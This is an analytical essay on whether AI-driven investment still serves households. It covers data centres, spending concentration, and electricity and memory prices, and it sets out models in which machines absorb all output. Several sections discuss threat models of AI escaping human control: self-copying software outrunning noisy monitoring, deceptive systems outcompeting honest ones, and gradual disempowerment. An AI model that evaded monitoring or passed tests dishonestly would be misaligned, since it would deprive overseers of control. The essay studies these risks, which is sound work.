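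American private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, by Furman's calculation. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), which attributes the decline to high mortgage rates. AI may have contributed to those rates. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes a common view that AI spending caused most of the past year's one-point rise in long-term interest rates, but the column doubts this. It is more confident that data centres are taking construction workers from other projects.

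### Which households do the spending

Consumption is added up in dollars, so richer households count for more, as they do in the market for medicines. Estimates of how much more vary. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported a calculation by Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, that the richest tenth by income accounted for 49.2 per cent of all consumer spending. Moody's later corrected its treatment of taxes. The table compares the estimates, and its last column shows how many times as much an average household in the top tenth spends as an average household in the other nine tenths.

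| Estimate | Year | Top tenth's share | Spending relative to other households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, original | mid-2025 | 49.2% | 8.7 times |
| Moody's, corrected for taxes | 2025 | 45.8% | 7.6 times |
| Government prototype combining a survey with national accounts | 2023 | 25.7% | 3.1 times |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics survey | 2024 | 22.9% | 2.7 times |

Horwich (2026) explains in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* that Moody's infers each income group's spending by estimating its savings and subtracting them from its after-tax income. Any error in the savings estimate therefore becomes an error in the spending estimate. If a group has $100 billion after tax and saves $30 billion, but Moody's estimates that it saves $15 billion, its spending will look 21 per cent too high.

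The economist Antoine Levy argues that Moody's estimate of the top tenth's share of spending is implausibly high. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), he points out that this group receives only 30 to 37 per cent of after-tax income and saves more of it than other people do, so its share of spending should be lower still. The consultancy Beacon Economics calls the Moody's figures almost certainly wrong in both level and trend. Zandi is not committed to the exact level, but maintains that the share has risen substantially over 30 to 35 years.

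The survey has the opposite weakness, since it captures less than 60 per cent of the spending in the national accounts and the richest people are the least willing to discuss their finances. The prototype scales the survey up to match the national accounts, but if the survey misses the very rich, the prototype probably does too. Levy's ceiling isn't strict either, because wealthy people can spend out of capital gains that don't count as income. A share between a quarter and a little over a third seems most likely. The trend is harder to judge, since the prototype shows 26.3 per cent in 2000 and hardly any change since.

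The AI boom has increased spending by shareholders. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. When he adds the stock-market boom to his simulation, the effect on GDP doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. So some of the consumption growth that seems to show ordinary households doing well is probably spending by shareholders who feel richer because of data centres.

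### Tracing output back to a buyer

Final demand leaves out most sales between companies. It doesn't include a bakery's electricity, for example, because the bakery uses it to make bread for sale. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis, which assigns every unit of output, including the bakery's electricity, to the final purchase it helped supply.

Take an economy with two industries, electricity and food. To make a dollar's worth of electricity, power companies use 10 cents of electricity and 5 cents of the food industry's output, in the form of crop waste that they burn. To make a dollar's worth of food, farmers and bakers use 20 cents of electricity and 10 cents of food. If E and F are the total outputs and e and f are what final buyers take, then

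E = 0.10E + 0.20F + e

F = 0.05E + 0.10F + f.

Solving the two equations gives

E = 1.125e + 0.25f

F = 0.0625e + 1.125f.

Every dollar of food that a household buys requires 25 cents of electricity. Making that food uses 20 cents directly, and the other 5 cents goes into producing the extra food and electricity used up in the process.

Suppose households buy $80 million of electricity and $320 million of food. Total electricity output is then $170 million, and all of it traces back to what households buy. Now an AI company trains a new model, using $40 million of electricity. Statisticians class this training as research, which counts as investment. The table shows what happens if power companies can expand and if they can't, assuming households keep buying the same amount of food. All figures are in millions of dollars at the original prices.

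| | Before | Power companies expand | Power companies can't expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity output | 170 | 215 | 170 |
| Traced to households | 170 | 170 | 125 |
| Traced to investment | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Investment's share | 0% | 21% | 26% |
| Electricity households buy directly | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Investment's share of electricity is much the same in the last two columns, but households lose nothing in one economy and half of their home electricity in the other. Tracing assigns output to buyers, but it doesn't measure what the other buyers would have had otherwise.

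### Where the tracing stops

The tracing also stops too early because investment counts as final demand. The $45 million of electricity is therefore attributed to the AI company, even if millions of people later use its model.

The same data centre can serve every kind of final demand, and Carpinelli and colleagues give examples. When a person pays for a ChatGPT subscription, the computing counts as consumption. When OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's servers, the computing counts as investment. When a car maker runs its production line with AI, the computing is an input to cars, and tracing assigns it to whoever buys them. A free chatbot funded by advertising doesn't appear in consumption, because the advertising is a cost of the products it promotes.

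Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on how computing divides between final buyers and other businesses, so they assume that a large share goes to final buyers. They calculate that a data centre in full use earns back its cost in about a year. A rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. These high rents are good evidence of demand for computing, but they don't show that the demand comes from households, because the "final buyers" include AI companies that rent chips to train new models.

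A more ambitious method would assign each data centre to the people who eventually buy what it helps produce. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's use serves households and 30 per cent goes into building the next model, which people use in the same proportions. Of the $45 million, $31.5 million would go to households at once, 70 per cent of the remaining $13.5 million in the next round, and so on until households had received all of it. The total would also be $45 million if only 1 per cent of each model's use served households, but the average wait would be 100 rounds instead of 1.4. At three years a round, that is 300 years instead of about four. Almost any output serves households eventually, so a useful measure has to include how long they wait.

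### Memory chips

When data centres and households buy the same goods, prices show some of the competition between them. The clearest case is memory chips, which go into phones and laptops as well as AI servers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that data centres have pushed up memory prices. It finds that such increases, together with higher software prices, were large enough to raise headline inflation. According to the National Memo, prices of computers and related equipment, after falling for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 3 per cent in three months. AI may not account for all of that rise, since tariffs and other costs also affect computer prices.

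The formula for eggs, Es / (Es − Ed), also works for a new buyer. It gives the share of the new buyer's purchases that comes from extra production, and other buyers give up the rest. Suppose, using invented elasticities, that Es is 0.2 for memory in the short run and the other buyers' Ed is −0.5. If data centres want extra chips equal to 10 per cent of output, the price rises by about 14 per cent, and 71 per cent of those chips come from other buyers. If Es is 2 once manufacturers have built new factories, the price rises by only 4 per cent, and 20 per cent of the chips come from other buyers. The formula is less reliable for an industry with a few large sellers, but other buyers do give up a larger share in the short run than in the long run.

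Memory makers can't expand quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues say that plants for the most advanced chips cost tens of billions of dollars and require expertise that few firms have. Carollo and colleagues expect that prices may rise further for a time because demand is growing faster than capacity. Manufacturers can switch existing capacity to different customers faster than they can add more. In December 2025 the American memory maker Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand, to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. Shoppers still wanted Crucial memory, but Micron expected to do better by selling to those customers.

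### Electricity

Households can put off buying a laptop more easily than they can stop using electricity. The best-known price rise was in the eastern United States, where the grid operator PJM serves all or part of thirteen states. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. In the July 2024 auction, which covered the year beginning June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt per day, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Electricity suppliers pay this cost and recover it through customers' bills, including those of households that have never used a chatbot.

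PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the auction without existing and expected data centres and attributed $9.3 billion of the cost, about 63 per cent, to them. This is the right kind of comparison because it changes only one cause. But the result depends on treating data centres as the newcomers. Removing the same amount of household demand would have lowered the price just as much, so the same method could be used to attribute $9.3 billion to air conditioning. The figure measures what households would save if the data centres disappeared, but who ought to pay is a separate question.

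Supply had almost no time to respond, since the auction was held less than a year before PJM needed the capacity. Much of the extra money therefore went to the owners of existing power stations. Construction is now responding, but slowly. Furman reports that spending on power projects, including oil and gas, rose by 6 per cent in the past year after adjusting for construction costs, while other non-residential building, excluding data centres, fell by 13 per cent.

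Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less in American states where demand had grown more, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Whether a new data centre raises or lowers a household's bill depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and how regulators divide the cost of expanding it.

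People who object to a data centre can do little about it by buying less electricity, but they can vote. CBS News reports that economists and investors expect the Democrats' victories in the November 2026 elections to make data centres slower and more expensive to build. As in the Soviet Union after 1962, people influenced production through politics where their purchases had little effect, although American voters didn't have to risk their lives.

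### Deferred consumption or output for machines

In the conventional view, investment is postponed consumption. Companies build data centres because they expect customers later, as Ford did when it spent $50 million on tools for the Mustang. Much of the money comes from the profits of companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, whose shareholders can sell their shares if they would rather spend the money now. If customers don't appear, the companies lose money and stop building, as Mises said they must. Carollo and colleagues find that consumers and firms are rapidly adopting AI, which supports this view, although most firms use it little or not at all.

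Alternatively, a growing part of output may go into making and running machines used mainly to produce better machines. Carollo and colleagues note that AI companies use data centres for research and training as well as for serving customers. Chips also become obsolete quickly, so part of each year's investment only replaces equipment bought a few years earlier, and GDP counts that replacement in full. Standard economics does not treat machines as users because, as Korinek (2018) puts it in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, humans absorb consumption spending and machines absorb investment spending.

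The conventional view currently fits the evidence better. Real consumption is growing, the buildout is about 2.5 per cent of GDP, and human investors can still withdraw their money. Furman estimates that if the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year, well short of a recession. But an economy in the early stages of serving machines would look much the same, because in both cases companies spend heavily now and promise benefits later.

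### Data that would separate them

The promised benefits have to arrive soon, because chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than railways. If the equipment and buildings last five years on average and companies want a return of 8 per cent, each year's $840 billion of investment has to earn about $210 billion a year for five years, after running costs. After five years of building at this rate, the total would be a little over $1 trillion a year, equal to nearly 5 per cent of what households now spend. Capital Economics told CBS News that the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to justify sustaining their level of investment. It thought this very unlikely, so it expects data-centre construction to slow.

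Where that revenue comes from matters as much as its size. Household subscriptions would count as consumption, and payments from bakeries, hospitals and builders would be part of the cost of what they sell to people. But if most of the revenue came from other AI companies spending investors' money to train models, the output would not yet have reached households. Statisticians could publish this split if cloud companies had to report how much computing they sell to each kind of customer, and how much AI companies use for training.

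In July the Federal Reserve (2026) published indicators for judging whether AI's effects remain concentrated in investment or have reached the labour market and productivity. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on productivity so far, and think the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. It also matters which industries become more productive. Faster productivity growth in chip design could simply mean more chips, whereas in housing, food or health care it would probably mean people get more for their money.

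A fall in human demand for AI would provide the best evidence of who the output is for. If people and ordinary businesses cut their spending on AI and companies then built fewer data centres, human customers would be directing the investment, even if the investment had been a mistake. If building continued for years without their spending, someone else would be paying for it.

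## A model of an economy in which machines make machines

Firms could in principle keep producing after people stop buying, if they made machines mainly for other firms that make machines. The economist Anton Korinek treats humans and machines as competing users of the same output, and finds that machines could take all of it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) explains how competitive markets could lead to that outcome while people own everything and every firm maximises its profit.

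### Output for people and output for machines

Korinek uses "absorption" for the resources that people or machines take in to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. People absorb food, housing and schooling, while machines absorb repairs, upgrades and replacements. All output goes to one or the other, so

Xh + Xm = Y

where Xh is what humans absorb, Xm is what machines absorb and Y is total output. The human absorption share is Xh/Y.

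Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applied this split to American spending in spring 2018. He counted household consumption (68 per cent of GDP) as human absorption, investment (18 per cent) as machine absorption, and government spending (17 per cent) as shared. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because Americans imported more than they exported. He warned that the figures severely understate what machines absorb, because the accounts treat most of what AI systems use as a running cost of business. But the investment figure also includes new housing.

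In Korinek's model, output depends on human labour, machine labour and something that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. People and machines each need a subsistence amount of output to replace themselves. Their numbers grow if they get more and shrink if they get less. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works out the case in which machines can do any job that people do:

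Y = T^α × (Ah × Lh + Am × Lm)^(1 − α).

T is the amount of land, Lh and Lm are the numbers of people and machines, and Ah and Am are their productivities. Suppose α is 1/2, T is 1, a machine does the work of four people, and each person or machine needs one unit of output. The table shows three economies that can sustain themselves at these invented values, with people and machines in millions.

| | No machines | As many people as possible | As many machines as possible |
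|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Machines | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Human absorption share | 100% | 67% | 0% |

The economy without people produces the most. The machines use up everything they make, so there is no shortage of demand, and Korinek therefore calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide it. He is right that such an economy could sustain itself, but that doesn't make it likely. The outcome depends largely on who owns the land. In the middle column, a person lives on one unit, of which a quarter is wages and three quarters is rent, so people survive there only because they own the land.

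Korinek finds that if machines keep getting more productive, wages and the number of people both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds: humans keep all machine income beyond the machines' upkeep, the scarce resources used to make human goods are useless to machines, or machine production requires something that only human labour can supply. The second condition already looks doubtful, since data centres and households compete for electricity.

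Korinek also predicts that the price of what machines absorb will fall faster than the price of what people absorb, if human goods take more human labour to produce. Suppose human labour makes up 60 per cent of the cost of human goods and 10 per cent of the cost of machine goods, and machine labour makes up the rest. If machine labour gets 20 per cent cheaper in a year while wages stay the same, human goods get 8 per cent cheaper and machine goods 18 per cent cheaper. If total spending is unchanged, the economy has grown by about 9 per cent measured in human goods and 22 per cent measured in machine goods. Darden's *AI and the Future of Work* reports that Korinek saw this pattern in American data, where the machine-driven economy had double-digit growth for two decades and the human-driven one was nearly stagnant in the second.

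This is weak evidence about whom an economy serves, because ordinary technical progress also makes computers cheaper, and people benefit when it does. The rise in memory prices in 2026 does not refute Korinek either, because it came from a shortage and his prediction concerns the long run.

### Hardware, electricity and a consumption good

Korinek shows that a machine-only economy can sustain itself but doesn't explain why profit-seeking firms would create one. Ely and Szentes start from an ordinary competitive economy. Firms combine hardware H and electricity E to produce output F(H, E), which they can turn into new hardware or consumption goods, one for one. Hardware lasts for one period, and the supply of electricity is fixed at 1. To sustain itself, the economy must replace H each period, which leaves F(H, 1) − H for people to consume.

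Software controls each machine. Every program has a number h, and it sends the first h units of the machine's output to new hardware and the rest to consumption goods. It also copies itself onto all the hardware it makes. Firms can't change the program, but they decide how much electricity the machine gets, so they can always switch it off.

A simple function shows what is at stake:

F(H, E) = 4HE / (H + E).

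With E = 1, consumption is 4H/(H + 1) − H, which is largest when H is 1. If the machines make only machines, all output goes into replacing hardware, so 4H/(H + 1) = H and H is 3.

| | Efficient economy | Machines only |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 | 3 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | 1/3 |
| Output per machine | 2 | 1 |
| Total output | 2 | 3 |
| Consumption | 1 | 0 |

The function is illustrative, but it satisfies most of the paper's conditions. Output rises with each input at a diminishing rate, doubling both inputs doubles output, and one machine can never make more than 4 units, however much electricity it gets. It fails one condition, the Inada condition, which requires the output added by an extra machine to grow without limit as hardware becomes scarce. In the example, an extra machine never adds more than 4 units. No function could satisfy this condition along with the others,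 because an extra machine can't add more than the most that one machine can make. Economists usually impose the condition to ensure that the best amount of hardware is above zero, and in the example it is 1.

### Why prices work when buyers can read the software

Efficient software has h = 1, so each machine replaces itself and the rest of its output goes to people. In the example, a firm runs such a machine on one unit of electricity, which costs 1, and sells one unit of consumption goods for 1. The firm also sells the machine's copy of itself for what it paid for the machine, so it breaks even.

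Suppose an error gives a few machines software with h = 1.1. On one unit of electricity, such a machine makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of consumption goods. If buyers can recognise the faulty software and refuse to pay for it, the copies are worth nothing. The firm would then earn 0.9 and pay 1 for electricity, so it would leave the machine off and the error would spread no further. Ely and Szentes prove that with such prices the efficient economy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few altered machines can't multiply faster than the rest.

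Transparency makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everybody expects faulty machines to sell for the normal price of 1, the extra tenth of a copy exactly makes up for the missing consumption goods. Firms then have no reason to avoid these machines, so the machines spread. In the example, no price in between would clear the market, because a firm that bought a faulty machine at a discount would make a loss on its copies. Even with perfect information, the efficient economy is therefore safe only if buyers expect other buyers to reject faulty machines.

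### What happens when they can't

If buyers can't tell programs apart, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. Machines with h = 1.1 then increase by 10 per cent a generation, while the others only replace themselves. If one machine in a million starts with the error, the faulty machines are as common as the others after about 145 generations.

Even this small error can ruin an economy if every machine has it and the owners run them all on equal shares of the electricity. The stock of machines grows by 10 per cent a generation, so each machine gets less electricity, and within about a dozen generations it can make only enough to replace itself. By then consumption has fallen to zero, even though the software would still put only the first 1.1 units into hardware.

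Ely and Szentes prove that in this case the machine-only economy is the only stable one. In the example, machines whose software made only half a copy and spent the other half unit on people would disappear, because their numbers would halve every generation. Hardware and electricity have a price of zero. People still own all the electricity, but it earns them nothing, so they can't buy anything. Their wants haven't changed, but in Mises's terms they have no ballots. His mechanism for punishing businessmen who disobey consumers also fails, because firms earn zero profit whether or not they serve people.

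### Why a noisy signal is not enough

Because real buyers know something about the machines they buy, Ely and Szentes let buyers in the model see a reading equal to the number of machines the seller's machine produced plus random noise X, which lies between −a and a. In the efficient economy every machine makes exactly one copy, so every reading falls between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers have no reason to doubt a machine with a reading in that range, but a reading above it reveals an error.

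Suppose buyers destroy every machine with a reading above the range. Software that makes h copies then multiplies each generation by at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the noise is below x. Let h be 1 + δ. The extra copies help the faulty machines in proportion to δ. To be caught, such a machine needs noise within δ of its maximum, and noise that large is rare. If the noise is triangular, meaning that small errors are the most common and the probability falls evenly to zero at the edges, the chance is δ²/(2a²). Halving the error therefore halves the advantage but reduces the chance of detection by three quarters. If δ is small enough, the advantage always wins.

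The table shows the growth factor per generation for triangular noise. Faulty machines spread if it is above 1.

| Extra copies per machine (δ) | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.919 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 1.00095 | 0.996 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 1.00005 |

Better monitoring stops larger errors but never all of them. Ely and Szentes conclude that if the signals are at all imperfect, the only stable economy is the one in which people consume nothing.

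The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, which depends heavily on precision. With noise up to 0.1, the fastest-spreading error takes about 2,800 generations to go from one machine in a million to half of them. With noise up to 0.01, it takes about 276,000. If a generation lasted a month, these times would be over 230 years and 23,000 years. They are upper limits, since real buyers would not destroy every suspicious machine, but they leave a society with good monitoring plenty of time to notice.

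The result also depends on the shape of the noise. Ely and Szentes assume that its probability density is continuous, so the largest measurement errors are vanishingly rare. If the noise were equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1, buyers would catch 5 per cent of the machines with δ = 0.01. The growth factor would be 0.96, and the error would die out. The assumption is reasonable, because most measurement errors look more like the triangular kind, but much of the argument depends on it.

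### Which assumptions matter

Ely and Szentes make some assumptions that favour people, such as that humans control the electricity. They also keep the software simple, and expect that a program able to respond to prices would only find more ways to spread. Other assumptions make the collapse easier.

The model depends on software that copies itself with small mistakes, which later copies inherit. Taken literally, this is a weak point, because a computer can compare two files and find a single wrong character. But Ely and Szentes describe the copying as a stylised picture of automated production, and mention AI systems that help to train other AI systems. A newly trained system differs from its predecessor throughout, so comparing their files reveals little about how the new one will behave. However, it may also inherit less, since developers redesign systems and borrow ideas from competitors.

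Buyers in the model judge each machine by one reading and cannot inspect it further. Copies share their software, so a buyer who could trace which machines were related could average their readings. With noise of up to 0.1, about 150 related machines would be enough to expose an error of 0.01. Nobody in the model can write better software either, despite the large reward for doing so. Hardware and electricity are free in the machine-only economy, so anybody who could build an efficient machine and prove its efficiency would get consumption goods for free.

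Owners could also scrap surplus machines. Ely and Szentes assume that this costs something, and say that free disposal would not change their results much. Free disposal would slow the damage, though. If every machine made 1.01 copies and owners scrapped the surplus, people could still consume 0.99 units instead of 1. Unless owners could tell which machines to scrap, software that made more copies would keep spreading. By the time each machine made two copies, people could consume at most 0.34 units.

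The paper also doesn't show the path from the efficient economy to the machine-only one, or what people would do in between. It proves that small errors can invade the efficient economy but not the machine-only one.

**Passive consumers.** People in the model own the electricity and the firms, and they always sell the electricity. An owner who withheld hers would achieve little on her own, unless she could use it herself. If people always had some use for more electricity at home, it would always have a price. A firm whose machine made only one copy of itself could not pay that price, so the machine-only economy could not exist. The efficient economy would still be unstable, and the model would no longer predict where the economy ends up. However, Hadfield and Koh suggest that automated production might worsen the price distortions that AI shopping agents can cause.

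**Fixed electricity.** In the model, machines crowd people out because both need electricity and nobody can expand the supply. Korinek agrees that scarcity of such resources is what endangers humans. If machines could also build power stations, people might consume more every year while their share of output shrank. Suppose people start with 70 per cent of output, and the amount they consume grows by 2 per cent a year while the amount machines use grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years people consume 2.7 times as much as before, but the human absorption share is about 5 per cent. Whether this would be a disaster depends on whether people could still reclaim the other 95 per cent.

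### Developers as breeders

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, argues that market competition is not blind natural selection. It responds to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argues that AI systems will evolve because they vary, some get copied more than others, and copies resemble their originals. Boudry and Friederich accept that this may be true, but point out that it is also true of dogs, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by deciding which ones reproduce. AI developers likewise decide which systems to build, release or withdraw, and they have good reasons to reject dangerous ones.

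Boudry and Friederich treat consumers as breeders whose preferences create the main selection pressures in a market, which is consumer sovereignty in biological terms. Their example is aviation, where passengers wanted safe flights and airlines that neglected safety lost business. They concede that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", meaning they reproduced without human control.

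In Ely and Szentes's economy, firms choose every machine they buy and control its electricity, and the software has no desire to survive, yet it makes slightly too many copies. Human selection can prevent this only if people can see the trait that matters and have a reason to reject it. In reply to the general worry about opaque AI, Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years, and that crops sometimes turned poisonous as a result. But people soon notice a poisonous potato, whereas a machine that makes 1.01 copies looks almost exactly like one that makes 1.

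Deliberate breeding could still prevent the outcome the theorem predicts. Suppose noise is up to 0.1, and an authority destroys the 2 per cent of machines with the highest readings, even if those readings are within the normal range. Ordinary machines lose 2 per cent of their copies, but machines with an error of 0.01 lose 4.5 per cent. Their numbers fall by about 1.6 per cent a generation relative to the ordinary ones, and every other error that adds copies also dies out. To make up for the losses, the ordinary software would have to make about 1.02 copies, which would reduce people's consumption by about 2 per cent. Ely and Szentes's firms don't do this because no single buyer gains from rejecting a machine that is almost certainly sound. The breeder therefore has to be responsible for the whole stock, as a manufacturer or a regulator might be.

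Such a rule works only if the readings reflect how machines will behave later, and the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that they always would. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but hard to regulate without measurable thresholds. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders selected animals for traits that didn't affect human control, whereas developers will probably select AI for intelligence, which might weaken that control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and his co-authors add that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, which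 makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that developers will be able to test only outward behaviour, and says that breeders always worked this way. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he observes that chess computers have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. That comparison proves little, because skill at chess doesn't help a system copy software or pass a test dishonestly, while skill at programming might. He argues more convincingly that a truly Darwinian story requires deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and that developers currently retrain systems they catch misbehaving.

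Müller and his co-authors also objected that users, competitors and criminals all take part in the selection, and that markets may favour speed over safety. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because humans choose the traits, and gives the example of the tobacco industry, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. This is a good reply to a claim about blind evolution, but a poor defence of consumer sovereignty, because the humans who choose the traits need not be consumers. If most buyers of machines are firms that make more machines, those firms choose the traits.

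## Which measures would detect an economy drifting from human needs

People could lose their influence over an economy without any single event they would notice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary improvements in AI could cause this even if no AI system seized power and nobody intended it. Many measurements economists already make, including elasticities, would look normal while it happened.

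### How influence could shrink

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an economy serves people partly because it can't run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, so firms need customers. About 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, whose wages pay for much of what customers buy. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people earn and spend less, and firms have less reason to make what they want. People could still vote and shop, but their choices would have less effect.

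Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may become richer while losing their say over where the economy goes, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer get what they need. Relative disempowerment can become severe while every elasticity stays the same. In the invented example below, output quadruples while household use grows by 18 per cent.

| | At first | Later |
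|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 400 |
| Used by households | 68 | 80 |
| Used by machines | 32 | 320 |
| Human absorption share | 68% | 20% |
| Production response | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output that changes when 1% of household demand shifts | 0.54% | 0.16% |

For the last row, suppose households lose interest in 1 per cent of what they buy and want other things instead. The share of all output that changes is

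1% × (household use / total output) × production response.

Households have as much influence as ever over the goods they buy, and an economist who studied those markets in both periods would report 0.8 each time. But households now buy a fifth of output instead of two thirds, so their influence over the whole economy has fallen by about 70 per cent.

This calculation assumes that companies build the same machines whatever households want. In the conventional view, investment is postponed consumption, so a shift in household demand should also change which machines companies build. If companies redirected 0.8 per cent of machine output in response, the last row would read 0.8 per cent in both periods. If they redirected 0.4 per cent, the later figure would be 0.48 per cent. As machines take a larger share of output, the response of investment matters more than the response of egg farmers,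 but nobody has a good estimate of the investment response. The closest available test is whether companies build fewer data centres when people spend less on AI.

The total for households can also hide absolute losses. Suppose the richest tenth accounted for 30 per cent of household spending at first and 60 per cent later. Use by the other nine tenths would fall by a third, from about 48 units to 32, even though total household use grew. A 1 per cent shift in what the other nine tenths want would change 0.38 per cent of output at first and 0.06 per cent later.

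### Counting what AI does

To track this drift, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard based on the same idea, collects indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social life. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses figures on AI investment, firms' adoption of AI, robots, computing's energy demand and movement between jobs. It explicitly does not estimate AI's causal effect on GDP, employment, productivity or inequality.

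Commenters on discussion forums often complain that such figures don't separate uses of AI that give people more influence from uses that take it away. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their software, or they may be building things they could never have built alone. If two households each let an agent spend $500 a month unsupervised, both add $500 to the total for unsupervised spending, even if one agent buys what its user would have chosen and the other buys whatever is listed first. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell these situations apart as an open question.

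Evidence about how people use AI systems would help detect this drift. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the system handles.

A low override rate could mean that the advice is good or that people don't read it. A company could find out which by planting bad recommendations. Suppose two managers each receive 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them deliberately bad, and each overrides 30. If one manager catches 18 of the bad ones and the other catches one, both have an override rate of 3 per cent, but only the first is making decisions. The test doesn't show whether managers would catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

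### Four kinds of drift

An economy can move away from human needs in at least four ways. Machines can absorb the output, sellers can shape people's tastes, agents can buy the wrong things, or spending can concentrate among a few people. The table shows how measures from the earlier cases would change if one of these happened and everything else stayed the same.

| Measure | Machines absorb output | Sellers shape tastes | Agents buy wrongly | Spending concentrates |
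|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production response (eggs) | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Market-size elasticity (medicines) | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Advertising elasticity (288 brands) | No change | Rises if persuasion works quickly | May rise | No change |
| Queues and unsold stock (Soviet shops) | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Agents' choices compared with users' own (shopping agents) | No change | No change | Gap widens | No change |
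| Top tenth's share of spending (data centres) | No change | No change | No change | Rises |
| Human absorption share (machine economy) | Falls | No change | No change | No change |

The production response and the market-size elasticity measure how strongly producers react to purchases. None of the four kinds of drift has to weaken that reaction. Bakers who respond perfectly to sales will respond perfectly to an agent's mistaken orders, and drug companies that follow spending will follow it just as closely when a tenth of the population does most of the spending. These elasticities can still help detect a fifth problem, the Soviet one, in which producers stop responding to purchases at all.

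The row for Soviet shops reads "no change" throughout on the assumption that prices are free to move. Queues and unsold coats appeared because the state fixed prices and paid factories whether or not their goods sold. In a market, falling prices clear the shelves, and an economy that had stopped serving most people might have no queues.

The human absorption share can also fall for harmless reasons, such as a country building railways, so a fall is only a reason to check whether investment still responds to what households want.

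Averaging all the measures into one index would obscure a large fall in any one of them. If one of five equally weighted measures fell by half, the index would fall by only 10 per cent. Influence also passes through several links, from people's wants to agents' purchases, and from purchases to output, so a weak link reduces the influence that reaches output. Suppose agents in the later economy of the growth example pass on only 0.7 of each change in their users' wants. A 1 per cent shift in wants then changes 0.11 per cent of output, a fifth of the original 0.54. Three links that each weakened by a fifth would together cut influence roughly in half, even if none looked alarming alone.

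Taste-shaping doesn't fit into this multiplication because it can happen without weakening any of the links. Only the advertising elasticity would react to it, and that elasticity misses tastes that form over decades, so this column of the table has the weakest coverage.

### A steep slope with little variation explained

An elasticity is one example of what statisticians call causal strength. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues compare several ways to measure causal strength in *Quantifying causal influences* (2013), and the differences between these measures matter for consumer sovereignty.

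The most familiar is the average causal effect, which is how far the average of Y moves when somebody sets X to a new value. The production response works the same way. Another measure is the fraction of the variation in Y that X causes. In the Galbraith model, output is Q = a·T + u, where T is taste and u is producers' own plans. If producers don't influence taste, this fraction is

a² × Var(T) / Var(Q).

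Suppose the slope a is 0.8 for bread and people's taste for it varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. If u, the part of output that changes for producers' own reasons, such as strikes or flour costs, has a standard deviation of 6 tonnes, taste causes 64/(64 + 36), or 64 per cent, of the variation in output. Now suppose the standard deviation of u rises to 80 tonnes. Taste then causes only 64/(64 + 6,400), or 1 per cent, of the variation, even though the slope is still 0.8 and bakers still cut output by 8 tonnes when people want 10 tonnes less.

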